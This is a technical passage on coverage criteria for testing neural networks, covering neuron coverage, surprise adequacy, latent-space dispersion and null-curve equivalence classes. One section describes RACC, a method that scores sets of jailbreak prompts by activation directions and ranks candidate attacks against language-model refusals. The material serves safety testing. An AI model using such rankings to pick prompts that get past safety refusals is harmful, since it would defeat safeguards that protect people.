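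Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the preceding layer as its conditions. The strictest analogue, sign-sign coverage, tests pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. To cover a pair, the tester needs two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off, while all other neurons in the first neuron's layer stay on or off as they were. One of their networks has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs between those layers alone.

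The paper illustrates the definition with a toy network whose first hidden layer has three neurons. One input gives these neurons sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and another gives −1, 2 and −1. A neuron is on if its sum is zero or more, so only the first neuron switches. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so it switches off as well, and this pair of neurons counts as covered.

Sun and colleagues regard this as evidence that the first neuron independently affects the one in the next layer, but in their example another neuron causes the change. The later neuron adds 2 times the first output, −7 times the second and 1 times the third. Its new sum, −14, comes entirely from the second neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2 without a change of sign. If only the first neuron had switched off, the sum would have fallen to 0, and the later neuron would have stayed on. MC/DC avoids this problem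 in ordinary programs because each condition is either true or false, so a condition that doesn't switch can't cause a change in the result.

Three further criteria replace one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value, and the developers decide what counts as large. None of the four criteria partitions the inputs, because each item requires two inputs. All four are based on the on/off patterns. A complete pattern fixes whether each neuron passes on its sum or zero, so within that pattern the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The patterns are therefore the closest counterpart to the paths through a program, but Sun and colleagues consider testing every pattern intractable.

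They also rank the criteria by strength. One criterion is weaker than another if every test set that fully satisfies the second also fully satisfies the first. Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, because a neuron that switches on or off between two inputs must be on for one of them. This ranking reflects how much testing the criteria require, but doesn't show that a stronger criterion finds more failures.

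On ten small networks for recognising digits, the generated tests reached 87 to 100 per cent sign-sign coverage, and between 6 and 19 per cent of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. But for each pair of neurons, the program looked for a second image as close as possible to the first, with the stated aim of finding good adversarial examples. Such a search might well have found them without any coverage criterion.

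### Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

To support their criteria, Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets. In LeNet-4, another digit network, one type of adversarial image raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent. But adding these images also doubled the size of the test set, and more images of any kind can reach more sections.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 ordinary photographs that covered 58.5 per cent of the sections in a small image classifier. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

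Their main study covered nine combinations of network and dataset, with data that included digits, photographs, driving scenes and spoken words. For each setting, they built 500 test sets of fixed size by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, then compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial inputs. If a coverage criterion indicates how well a set reveals failures, coverage should rise with the share of adversarial inputs.

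In the sets of 1,000 inputs, the coverage measures usually didn't have even a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more). Across 29 combinations of network and type of alteration, correlations for the original neuron coverage ranged from −0.86 to 0.34. Multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in one case and a negative one in 13. Strong neuron activation did best, with at least moderate positive correlations in five cases. The results also varied with the type of alteration. When the researchers blocked out parts of driving images for Chauffeur, strong neuron activation had a correlation of 0.81 and multisection coverage had one of −0.99.

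Chen, Yan and colleagues also made test sets from ordinary inputs only and found at most weak correlations between coverage and the share of inputs the network got wrong. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because large random sets have similar error rates, which leaves little variation for even a good criterion to detect. For a network that is wrong on 35 per cent of images, the error rate in a random set of 1,000 typically varies by only about 1.5 percentage points.

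Other studies reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and colleagues, 2019) found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided input space, while ordinary images were very sparse in it. It attributed the reported successes of coverage to the adversarial search that came with it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 2023) found coverage criteria inadequate for choosing ordinary images that reveal many faults, which addresses the gap left by the random sets.

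Testers could also use coverage to decide which tests to run first. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that this is neither effective nor efficient, although it promotes a rival method.

### Why the criteria fail

With plain neuron coverage, a few inputs often activate nearly all the neurons, which leaves too little for further tests to cover. DeepXplore reached 100 per cent coverage in three digit-recognition networks from nine starting images, in less than eight seconds per network, after Pei and colleagues excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs gave nearly full coverage, and notes that unusual behaviour can still appear after that. In the largest part of Rambo, 100 unaltered images activated 97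 per cent of the neurons, and 7,000 altered images added less than one percentage point.

The tester can make the criterion harder to meet by raising the threshold. At 0.75, the full set of 10,000 test digits activated only 58 to 84 per cent of the neurons in the same digit networks. But the detector's failures don't determine where the threshold should be, so the same images can get a high or a low score depending on the threshold the tester chooses.

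Another weakness is the assumption that single neurons stand for single features. Pei and colleagues justify neuron coverage by saying that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature independently of the others. They imagine that a network with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red might mistake a clown for a car. They concede in a footnote that one can't always assign a neuron to a particular object or property.

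If a feature is spread over several neurons, thresholds on single neurons can miss it. Suppose the pedestrian detector represents contrast along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons. An image with outputs (0.45, 0.45) has a value of 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.63 along this direction but activates neither neuron at a threshold of 0.5. An image with outputs (0.6, 0.1) has a value of only 0.44 but activates the first neuron. Neuron coverage would count only the second image, even though the first has more contrast.

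Finer sections don't fully solve this, because the tester still counts each neuron's sections separately. A test set can reach every section of both neurons without including every combination of their outputs, so it can miss a detector failure that occurs only when the first output is high and the second is low. Counting combinations of sections would require a test of that case, but the number of combinations quickly exceeds the size of any possible test set. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) objects more generally to dividing continuous outputs into sections, and instead compares whole activation vectors with those from the training data.

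Adversarial images also undermine the homogeneity assumption. Chen, Yan and colleagues explain their results by noting that such images are spread over the same regions as ordinary ones. An ordinary image that the network gets right can therefore cover the same items as an altered one that it gets wrong, so testing the first doesn't reveal the failure on the second. Smaller cells can separate the two, but if cells keep shrinking, almost every photograph soon has its own, as happens with top-k patterns. A passed test then provides no information about other images.

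Strong neuron activation probably did best because a partition helps most when a few of its cells have failure rates far above average. There is no reason to expect more failures in one of the 1,000 sections of a neuron's normal range than in another. But an output higher than any seen in training suggests that the input is unfamiliar, and networks may fail more often on those. The advantage was small, and it partly depended on how the adversarial images were made. The cruder method, which doesn't try to keep the changes small, tended to produce more extreme outputs.

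### Replies and later work

Supporters of structural coverage have mostly responded by changing what they count. *Themis* (2024) lists criteria based on combinations of neurons within a layer and on chains of connected neurons. One of these, *NPC* (2022), follows paths through the network to describe its decision logic. These criteria address the complaint that neuron coverage ignores how neurons work together. They also create many more items to cover, so testers need evidence that the additional items correspond to different failure rates.

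Sun and colleagues defend coverage on more modest grounds. They accept that how far coverage ensures correct behaviour is debatable even in ordinary software, but say that high coverage can increase users' confidence in a program. They consider a network robust if coverage is high and the share of adversarial examples found is low. This is a reasonable use of their tool, though the share of adversarial examples provides most of the information about failures.

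*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still draws the analogy with code despite the criticism. It argues that tests are more likely to find faults when they cover more program statements, and that neuron activity should play the same role in networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) is a comprehensive survey of the field. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026) critically reviews one of the newer criteria, which measures whole layers and accounts for the distribution of their activations.

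## Coverage along directions in the network's representation

A threshold on one neuron can miss a feature that several neurons share, as the contrast example showed. Testers can avoid depending on which neurons carry a feature by measuring an image's activation vector along a direction that combines many neurons, or by measuring how far the whole vector is from those of other images.

### More features than neurons

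A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the pedestrian detector has a layer of two neurons that must represent three features: low contrast, a small figure and an umbrella. Training could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. These values can be negative because they are the neurons' sums before the non-linear function. An image with only a small figure gives h = (−0.5, 0.87). Its projection is 1 onto the second direction and about −0.5 onto each of the others. The next layer can identify the feature by ignoring negative projections.

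The arrangement works only if few features occur together. A small, low-contrast figure under an umbrella has all three features, and their vectors add up to zero. The layer's output is then the same as for an image with none of the features. A test set could therefore cover each feature separately and still miss this case.

Larger layers have less interference. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product within about 0.016 of zero, so a layer can represent far more than 4,000 nearly independent features, but each neuron then takes part in many of them. Even in the toy layer, the first neuron's value changes with all three features, so no threshold on it can isolate one. Researchers are still studying how much real networks rely on superposition, but they often find neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

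### Three ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. The tester runs a set of images through the network, subtracts the average activation vector from each image's activation vector, and finds the direction along which the results vary most. This is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the toy layer, PCA would give two perpendicular directions, which could match at most one of the three features. A direction with a lot of variation may also have little to do with the network's answers. For street images, the first component might follow overall brightness.

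To find a concept vector, the tester collects images with and without some property and takes the difference between their average activation vectors. The tester can also train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary. If high-contrast images average (4, 6) in a layer of two neurons and low-contrast images average (1, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). The projections of the two averages onto this direction are 7.2 and 2.2.

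Concept vectors share the main weakness of operating categories, which is that someone has to think of the property first. They can also capture other properties that occur alongside the intended one. If most of the low-contrast examples come from night drives, w may represent darkness rather than low contrast.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels and can find more directions than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

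f = ReLU(Ah + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is a list of feature strengths, and each column of the matrix D is a feature direction of length 1. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder with three columns in D could recover all three directions of the toy layer if most of its training images contain only one of the features.

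A tester could then check which features a test set activates, as with neuron coverage. People usually name a feature after looking at the images that activate it most, which can mislead them. For example, the "animal" dimension also had high values for cages. The features also depend on the length of the feature list, since a longer list may split "umbrella" into open and closed umbrellas. If the tester made a cell for every combination of active features, few images would share a cell, as with patterns of active neurons.

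### Surprise as distance from the training data

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* proposes measuring the distance between an input's activation vector and those of the training data, on the assumption that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. This measure, called surprise adequacy, has two versions and doesn't require anyone to find directions.

The likelihood version estimates how densely the training vectors fill the space around the new one. Each of the N training vectors hᵢ contributes a bell-shaped function K, centred on itself:

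density(h) = (1/N) Σ K(h − hᵢ)

surprise(h) = −log density(h)

Having fewer training vectors near h means a lower density and a higher surprise. The calculation is impractical for all neurons at once, so testers use a single layer and leave out neurons whose values hardly vary.

The distance version is for classifiers. The tester finds the training vector nearest to h in the class that the network assigned to the image. Let a be the distance from h to this training vector, and b the distance from this training vector to the nearest one in any other class. The surprise is a/b, so if a = 3 and b = 4, the surprise is 0.75. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, so the tester can use only the likelihood version.

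To turn surprise into a coverage criterion, the tester sets an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The study used U = 2 and n = 1,000 for the distance version, so each bucket was 0.002 wide.

An image has only one surprise value, so it can't fall into two buckets. The buckets and one extra cell for values outside their range form a partition, unlike the items of neuron coverage. But images in the same bucket share only a similar distance from the training data, and they may differ from it in different ways. A snowy street and an overexposed sunny one could share a bucket, and passing a test on one would be weak evidence about the other.

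Some failures also produce little surprise. The distance version compares an image with training images of the class the network chose, even if that class is wrong. If a man in a dark coat produces almost the same activations as an empty road, the detector reports no pedestrian. The surprise is low because the activations are close to those for training images of empty roads. The metamer experiments suggest that such pairs of images exist but don't measure how often they occur in traffic.

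Surprise appears to be related to failure on ordinary images. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks were less accurate on the most surprising test images than on random sets of test images, which suggests that failure rates differ between buckets.

The study also measured how coverage grew as the researchers added altered images. For Dave-2, a steering network, 5,614 ordinary images covered 30 per cent of the likelihood buckets. Adding 700 images with one black rectangle raised coverage to 42 per cent, another 700 with several rectangles added nothing, and a further 700 with altered lighting raised it to 76 per cent. Each addition was the same size but the gains differed, which suggests that surprise coverage depends on more than the number of test images.

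The researchers then tried using surprise to choose images for further training. They drew 100 adversarial or synthetic images from the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of the surprise range, or from the full range, and trained existing networks on them for five more rounds. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations, compared with about six expected by chance. In one case, the digit network's accuracy on adversarial images was still only 28.7 per cent after training on the full range, compared with 15.6 per cent after training on the least surprising quarter.

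### Measuring the spread of a test set

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion that considers how a whole layer's outputs are distributed over the test set. For each layer, the tester calculates the covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of each of the m neurons and the covariance of each pair, a measure of how strongly the two vary together. The layer's score is the average absolute size of the entries,

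(1/m²) Σ |Cᵢⱼ|

and the scores of all layers add up to the total. This takes account of neurons working together without listing their combinations.

For a layer of two neurons with variances of 4 and 1, the score is 1.25 if they vary independently. If they are perfectly correlated, their covariance is 2 and the score is 2.25. So for a given spread in each neuron, the score is highest when all the tests lie on one straight line, even though this leaves most of the layer's space empty. Because the criterion has no cells, testers also can't use it to find which kind of image is missing.

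Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019) had earlier described test sets by where their images fall in the network's last-layer space, in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*. They call one of their four measures equivalence partitioning, but it only checks whether every output class has the same number of tests. Another is the share of tests near the centre of their class, which they want to be close to zero. The remaining two measure how many tests have middling confidence, for each class and for each pair of classes.

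A test set that meets these goals consists mainly of images that are hard for the network. Mani and colleagues report that the accuracy of VGG-19 and ResNet-20 fell by more than 70 per cent on such sets. This indicates that an image's position in the space is related to whether the network misclassifies it.

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, reduce the idea to an average distance. For each class i, they calculate the centre cᵢ, the average activation vector of the training images in that class. They then average the distances between this centre and the test images that truly belong to the class:

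LSCDᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σ |h − cᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of those test images. The overall LSCD is the mean over all classes. Because it uses the correct class instead of the network's answer, it can register the man in the dark coat, whose activation vector would be far from the centre for pedestrians. The tester therefore has to label every image.

Vekariya and colleagues compared LSCD with surprise coverage using mutation testing, in which testers plant faults and see whether a test set reveals them. They trained 129 faulty networks, called mutants, with 15 kinds of fault, such as wrong labels, noisy images or an unsuitable learning rate. A mutant's mutation score is the share of test images on which its answer differs from that of the original network. They report these correlations with the mutation score:

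| Measure | Digits | House numbers | Traffic signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| LSCD | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | −0.94 | −0.93 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

LSCD has a clearly stronger correlation than surprise coverage, and it took less than three minutes to calculate for all the mutants, compared with 100 minutes for surprise coverage. But accuracy has the strongest correlation and needs the same labels, so the comparison gives testers little reason to calculate LSCD.

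The correlation for accuracy is partly a result of arithmetic, because the original digit network is right on 98.6 per cent of the ordinary test images. On those images, a mutant's rate of disagreement with the original can therefore differ from the mutant's error rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Every measure has a separate value for each mutant, so the correlations largely show which mutants are badly broken. To find out whether LSCD can be used to identify a good test set, researchers would have to keep the network fixed and compare many test sets.

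In a small comparison, Vekariya and colleagues altered images with effects such as fog, blur and changed contrast, and collected those that the networks got wrong. These images had a much higher LSCD than the ordinary test images, at about 57 compared with 25 for digits and 188 compared with 56 for traffic signs. For house numbers, LSCD rose from 6.1 to 10.7, while surprise coverage fell from 0.62 to about 0.5. However, a network that misclassifies an image will often place it far from the centre of its correct class, so LSCD should be high for images selected because the network got them wrong.

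LSCD values also have no common scale. Ordinary test images score 25 for digits and 6 for house numbers, although both networks have ten output classes. A tester can use LSCD to compare two test sets on one network, but can't tell from a score of 25 alone whether a test set is thorough enough.

### Safety directions in a language model

Language models have an even larger input space to test. Some safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of such prompts by the directions they cover in the model's representation space.

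They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm in a benchmark. They run the prompts through the model, record the activation vectors at a middle layer, and subtract the average, μ. PCA then gives the 64 directions v₁ to v₆₄ along which the prompts vary most, and the space that these span is what they treat as safety-related. For any new prompt x, its value on direction j is

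fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

They also sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters according to these 64 values, using k-means, which assigns each prompt to the nearest of 32 centres. Each of their six criteria is the number of items that the test set covers, divided by the number of items available. They calculate the scores for four of the model's 32 layers, 15 to 18, and average them. The default settings are:

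| Criterion | An item is covered if at least one test prompt... | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | has a value above 5 on that direction | 64 |
| Top-k feature coverage | has that direction among its two highest | 64 |
| Feature intensity coverage | falls in that tenth of a direction's range | 640 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | is nearest to that cluster's centre | 32 |
| Pairwise concept coverage | has values above 2.5 on both directions of that pair | 2,016 |
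| Cluster boundary coverage | is nearest to that cluster's centre but more than 8 away from it | 32 |

The first three criteria treat directions separately and adapt neuron coverage, top-k coverage and multisection coverage. The others measure combinations of directions. Only the clusters partition the prompts, since each prompt has one nearest centre. Pairwise coverage can rise quickly. One prompt in the study had values above 2.5 on 24 directions, so it alone covered 276 pairs, or 14 per cent of the total.

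The term "safety directions" may be misleading, because all the calibration prompts are harmful and PCA therefore finds the ways in which harmful prompts differ from each other. If harmfulness shifted every activation vector by the same amount, subtracting the average would remove that shift, and none of the 64 directions would represent it. Wei and colleagues label five of the first ten components as deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. These look like topics, which are useful for judging how varied a test set is but may have little to do with whether the model refuses.

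PCA also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line. As written, the formulas for safety feature coverage and pairwise coverage count only large positive values. Reversing the sign of a component could therefore change both scores even if the model and prompts stay the same.

In their evaluation, Wei and colleagues started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added an equal number of further prompts of four kinds. They used three models with about seven billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) and two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average change in coverage for the six RACC criteria and five neuron-based criteria, including Yuan and colleagues' layer-wise criterion.

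| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rephrased copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The results are clearest for harmless prompts, which greatly raise the neuron-based scores but hardly affect RACC. The neuron-based scores presumably rise because harmless prompts cover subjects that the harmful ones don't. The layer-wise criterion rose by 8.5 per cent with harmless prompts on SorryBench and by only 1.2 per cent with jailbreaks. A tester who wants varied tests of refusal has good reason to prefer RACC. However, a model can also fail by refusing a harmless request, and a criterion designed to ignore harmless prompts doesn't count tests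 for that failure.

The evidence that RACC responds specifically to jailbreaks is weaker. With Vicuna on SorryBench, jailbreaks and other harmful prompts both raised the score by 7.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues report three more sets of results for this model and benchmark at the same default settings. The gain from jailbreaks was 4.4 percentage points larger than the gain from other harmful prompts in one set, 0.3 points larger in another, and 3 points smaller in the third. The choice of prompts seems to matter at least as much as whether they are jailbreaks.

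Wei and colleagues also varied the thresholds and the numbers of bins and clusters, and concluded that the main trends hold in all configurations. Their figures for Vicuna contradict this for jailbreaks. Across both benchmarks, jailbreaks raised coverage more than other harmful prompts in only 4 of 36 settings and tied with them in three.

RACC does better as a measure of variety. Wei and colleagues compared sets of 100 prompts drawn from two, five or ten categories of harm. The RACC score was 21 per cent higher with five categories than with two, and 52 per cent higher with ten. The average score for the neuron-based criteria hardly changed.

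Another experiment used RACC to decide which prompts to use first, ranking small batches by how much each would add to coverage. Half the prompts in the pool were harmless or rephrased copies. With the three single-direction criteria on SorryBench, 75 per cent of the prompts in the first half of the ranking were useful, compared with 25 per cent for the neuron-based criteria. Ranking by neuron coverage was therefore worse than a random order, which would give about 50 per cent.

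RACC also helped to find successful attacks in a pool where 70 per cent had failed. After half the batches, the RACC rankings had found between 110 and 115 successful prompts on average, compared with 89 for the neuron-based ranking. This is better evidence of practical value than the coverage scores, because it counts successful attacks. But the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether the method works on much larger ones.

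### Readable features and used features

All of these methods read something from the activations, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. A property can be clearly detectable in one layer's activations even if later layers don't use that information.

For example, high-contrast images averaged (4, 6) and low-contrast images (1, 2), so their projections onto the contrast direction w = (0.6, 0.8) differ clearly, at 7.2 and 2.2. Suppose the next layer calculates the "pedestrian" score as 4h₁ − 3h₂, which is −2 for both averages. A tester could use w to sort images by contrast almost perfectly, but the pedestrian score would not depend on that direction.

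To check for this, the tester changes the projection and leaves the rest of the activation vector alone. Replacing h with

h′ = h + (c − w·h)w

sets the projection onto w to a chosen value c. The tester then runs the remaining layers on h′ and compares the output with the original one. In the example, raising the projection of (1, 2) from 2.2 to 7.2 gives exactly (4, 6), and the score stays at −2. Moving the same distance, 5, along (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the score by 25, so that is the direction the detector uses.

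In a real network, a large enough push in almost any direction may disrupt the output, so testers should also try random directions and keep c within the range that real images produce. A direction may also matter only in combination with another. For example, if low contrast affects the answer only when the pedestrian is far away, testers who try only a few nearby pedestrians would wrongly conclude that contrast doesn't affect the network's answer.

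Concept vectors and sparse-autoencoder features are easy to check in this way because each is a single direction, but the methods used to find them don't guarantee that they will pass. PCA components need the same check. Wei and colleagues mention earlier research in which changing a language model's activations along certain directions steered its behaviour. That is causal evidence for those directions, but Wei and colleagues never changed the projections onto their own 64 directions, so they haven't shown that the model uses them.

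Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024), in *DeepKnowledge*, claim to establish a causal relationship between certain neurons and a network's performance. But they select the neurons by comparing how their activations are distributed in two datasets, which can only show an association.

Surprise adequacy gives equal weight to differences along directions the network uses and directions it doesn't, so an image can be surprising because of something that has no effect on the network's answer. It also provides no single direction to change.

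This objection also applies to LSCD, even though Vekariya and colleagues calculate it from the scores that the network converts directly into class probabilities. Adding 5 to all ten scores leaves every probability unchanged but moves the vector by 5 × √10, or about 16, while the average distance for ordinary digits is only 25. Part of the distance can therefore come from a difference that the network doesn't use.

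A feature that can be read from the network's representation may still be good enough for finding failures even if the network ignores it. If the detector responds to darkness, and dark scenes in the test data usually have low contrast, sorting by contrast will still separate out many of the failures. The partition will stop working when low contrast no longer goes with darkness, for example when the makers begin testing in well-lit tunnels where many people wear grey coats. The causal check shows which property the tester should follow in that case, but the tester still needs failure rates from labelled images to show that the failures are concentrated at one end of the direction.

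### Layers, calibration data and retraining

Different layers can give opposite results. The surprise adequacy study used the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. For one attack on digits, the likelihood version had an AUC of 0.99 in the first layer and 0.38 in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images tended to be less surprising than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it detected one attack best in an early layer, with an AUC of 0.93 that fell to 0.59 in the deepest layer. For another attack, the AUC was 0.63 in the first layer and almost 1 near the end. Testers looking for unknown failures can't tell in advance which layer will show them.

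RACC also depends on its calibration data. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and then scored test sets of equal size. A set that matched only one of the categories scored 10 per cent lower than a set that matched both, and a set that matched neither scored 25 per cent lower. They regard this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that a test set about a danger missing from the calibration data will score poorly, however important that danger is.

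The size of the calibration set also limits the number of directions. After the average is subtracted, 100 prompts can vary in at most 99 directions and ten prompts in at most nine. With only ten calibration prompts, jailbreaks raised the RACC score less than other harmful prompts did, but with 20 they raised it more, as expected. Wei and colleagues also tried 128 components, but unless they enlarged the calibration set, at least 29 of those components can't reflect any variation among its prompts.

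Retraining can change the directions even if the network's behaviour stays the same. If two neurons swap places along with all their weights, the network gives the same answers, but the contrast direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). Retraining from a different random start may rearrange the neurons in this way or produce different features. Testers can recalculate a concept vector from the same labelled images, and the new vector is still meant to measure contrast. With PCA and sparse autoencoders, they have to work out which new direction, if any, corresponds to an old one.

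Surprise also depends on the training data. If the detector's makers add a difficult test image to the training set, the image becomes its own nearest neighbour, provided that the retrained network assigns it the same class in both roles. Its distance-based surprise is then zero, so it falls outside the buckets, which cover only values above zero. Surprise coverage can therefore fall after retraining even if the test set is the same and the detector has improved.

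## Equivalence classes computed from the trained network

A tester may be able to read contrast from a detector's activations even if the detector never uses it. One way to avoid this problem is to group images by the network's output alone, so that two images are equivalent if the trained network gives the same output for both. Because the weights are fixed and the testers have them, they can in principle calculate these equivalence classes.

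### The linear regions of a small network

Consider a toy pedestrian detector with two inputs between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, is the brightness of a patch where a pedestrian might be standing, and the second, x₂, is the brightness of the background. The detector has two neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.2)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the detector reports a pedestrian if y is above zero. A pale jacket on a dark road, at (0.8, 0.3), and a dark coat in snow, at (0.3, 0.8), both give y = 0.3. A grey coat against a concrete wall, at (0.5, 0.5), gives y = 0, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

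Each neuron switches on or off at a straight line in the square of possible inputs. The two lines divide the square into three regions, and within each region the network computes a single linear formula.

| Region | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Patch brighter than the background by more than 0.2 | First | x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 |
| Patch darker than the background by more than 0.2 | Second | x₂ − x₁ − 0.2 |
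| Difference of 0.2 or less | Neither | 0 |

Both neurons can't be on together, because the patch can't be both brighter and darker than the background.

Every ReLU network has this structure. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space in two, and neurons in later layers divide the resulting regions further. Each final region corresponds to one pattern of neurons being on or off, and Sun and colleagues thought there were too many of these patterns to test.

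Even if there were fewer regions, they would be the wrong groups for this purpose. Inputs in the toy detector's first region get different outputs, ranging from just above 0 to 0.8. The pale jacket and the dark coat get the same output but are in different regions.

### Changing an image without changing the output

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, group inputs by output instead. They build on a method by Benfenati and Marta, which measures the distance between two inputs by the difference between their outputs:

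distance(x, x′) = |F(x) − F(x′)|

where F is the function that the network computes. The pale jacket and the dark coat are at distance zero, although they are different inputs.

A null curve is a path through input space along which the output never changes. Starting from the pale jacket at (0.8, 0.3), a tester can brighten the patch and the background equally, moving through (0.9, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.5), and y stays at 0.3. No null curve connects the pale jacket to the dark coat at (0.3, 0.8), because every path between them crosses the band where the output is zero.

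Benfenati and Marta count two inputs as equivalent only if a null curve connects them. All inputs with the same output form a classification cluster, which can contain several such equivalence classes. In the toy detector, the cluster with output 0.3 consists of two parallel line segments, one for bright patches and one for dark patches.

To find a null curve, the tester needs the directions that leave the output unchanged at a given point. The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input. In the toy detector's first region, the gradient is (1, −1), so the direction (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged because 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

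If a network has several outputs, their gradients form the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian. The directions of no change are the vectors v for which Jv = 0, and together they make up the null space. For a network with n layers, the chain rule gives

J = Jₙ × ... × J₂ × J₁

where each factor is the Jacobian of one layer at the current point. A curve is null if its direction is in the null space at every point along it.

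The null space is usually very large. For a network with one output and a 784-pixel input image, it has 783 dimensions, or 784 where the gradient is zero. This fits the metamer experiments, in which images that looked like noise belonged to the same network class as ordinary photographs.

Benfenati and Marta used differential geometry and replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation. Peleska and colleagues show that ordinary calculus is enough, and that setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to zero makes it possible to use the exact network instead of an approximation.

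Exactly equal outputs are too much to ask of photographs, since a network hardly ever gives two of them the same probabilities to the last decimal. Peleska and colleagues therefore add a final function for each possible answer k:

Ωₖ = Σ ReLU(pᵢ − pₖ)

The sum runs over all answers i, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to answer i. The function is zero exactly when no other answer is more probable than k. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1 for a car, 0.2 for a person and 0.7 for no obstacle, the function for "no obstacle" is 0. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the function for "no obstacle" is 0.2.

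With this function, the output is zero for every image that the network classifies as "no obstacle". The gradient is also zero everywhere inside this set, so a straight line between two of these images is a null curve as long as the decision stays the same along it. In practice, the tester can therefore mostly avoid using null spaces and instead blend one image gradually into the other, checking whether the network's decision changes.

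### Digits in place of obstacles

Peleska and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They treated the digits 0, 1 and 2 as three types of obstacle and the digits 3 to 9 as "no obstacle". Their small network had a single 3 by 3 filter, a layer of 128 neurons and four outputs, and was 98.99 per cent accurate.

Peleska and colleagues' program goes through the training images one at a time and looks for a suitable straight line to an image that already has a class. If it finds one, the image joins that class. Otherwise it starts a new class. This can produce more classes than necessary, since a later image might have linked two of them, but they report that this rarely happened.

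| Correct answer | Training images | Connected classes | Misclassified images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,923 | 1 | 0 | 6 minutes |
| 1 | 6,742 | 2 | 1 | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 5,958 | 1 | 6 | 29 minutes |
| No obstacle | 41,377 | 1 | 5 | 3 hours 23 minutes |

Apart from 12 misclassified images, the training set fell into five classes. Sorting the images by the network's four answers would have given almost the same result. Grouping by patterns of active neurons put nearly every photograph in its own class, but these five classes are so large that they hardly distinguish one image from another. If a pedestrian detector behaved similarly, a child close to the car and a distant adult in the rain could be in the same class.

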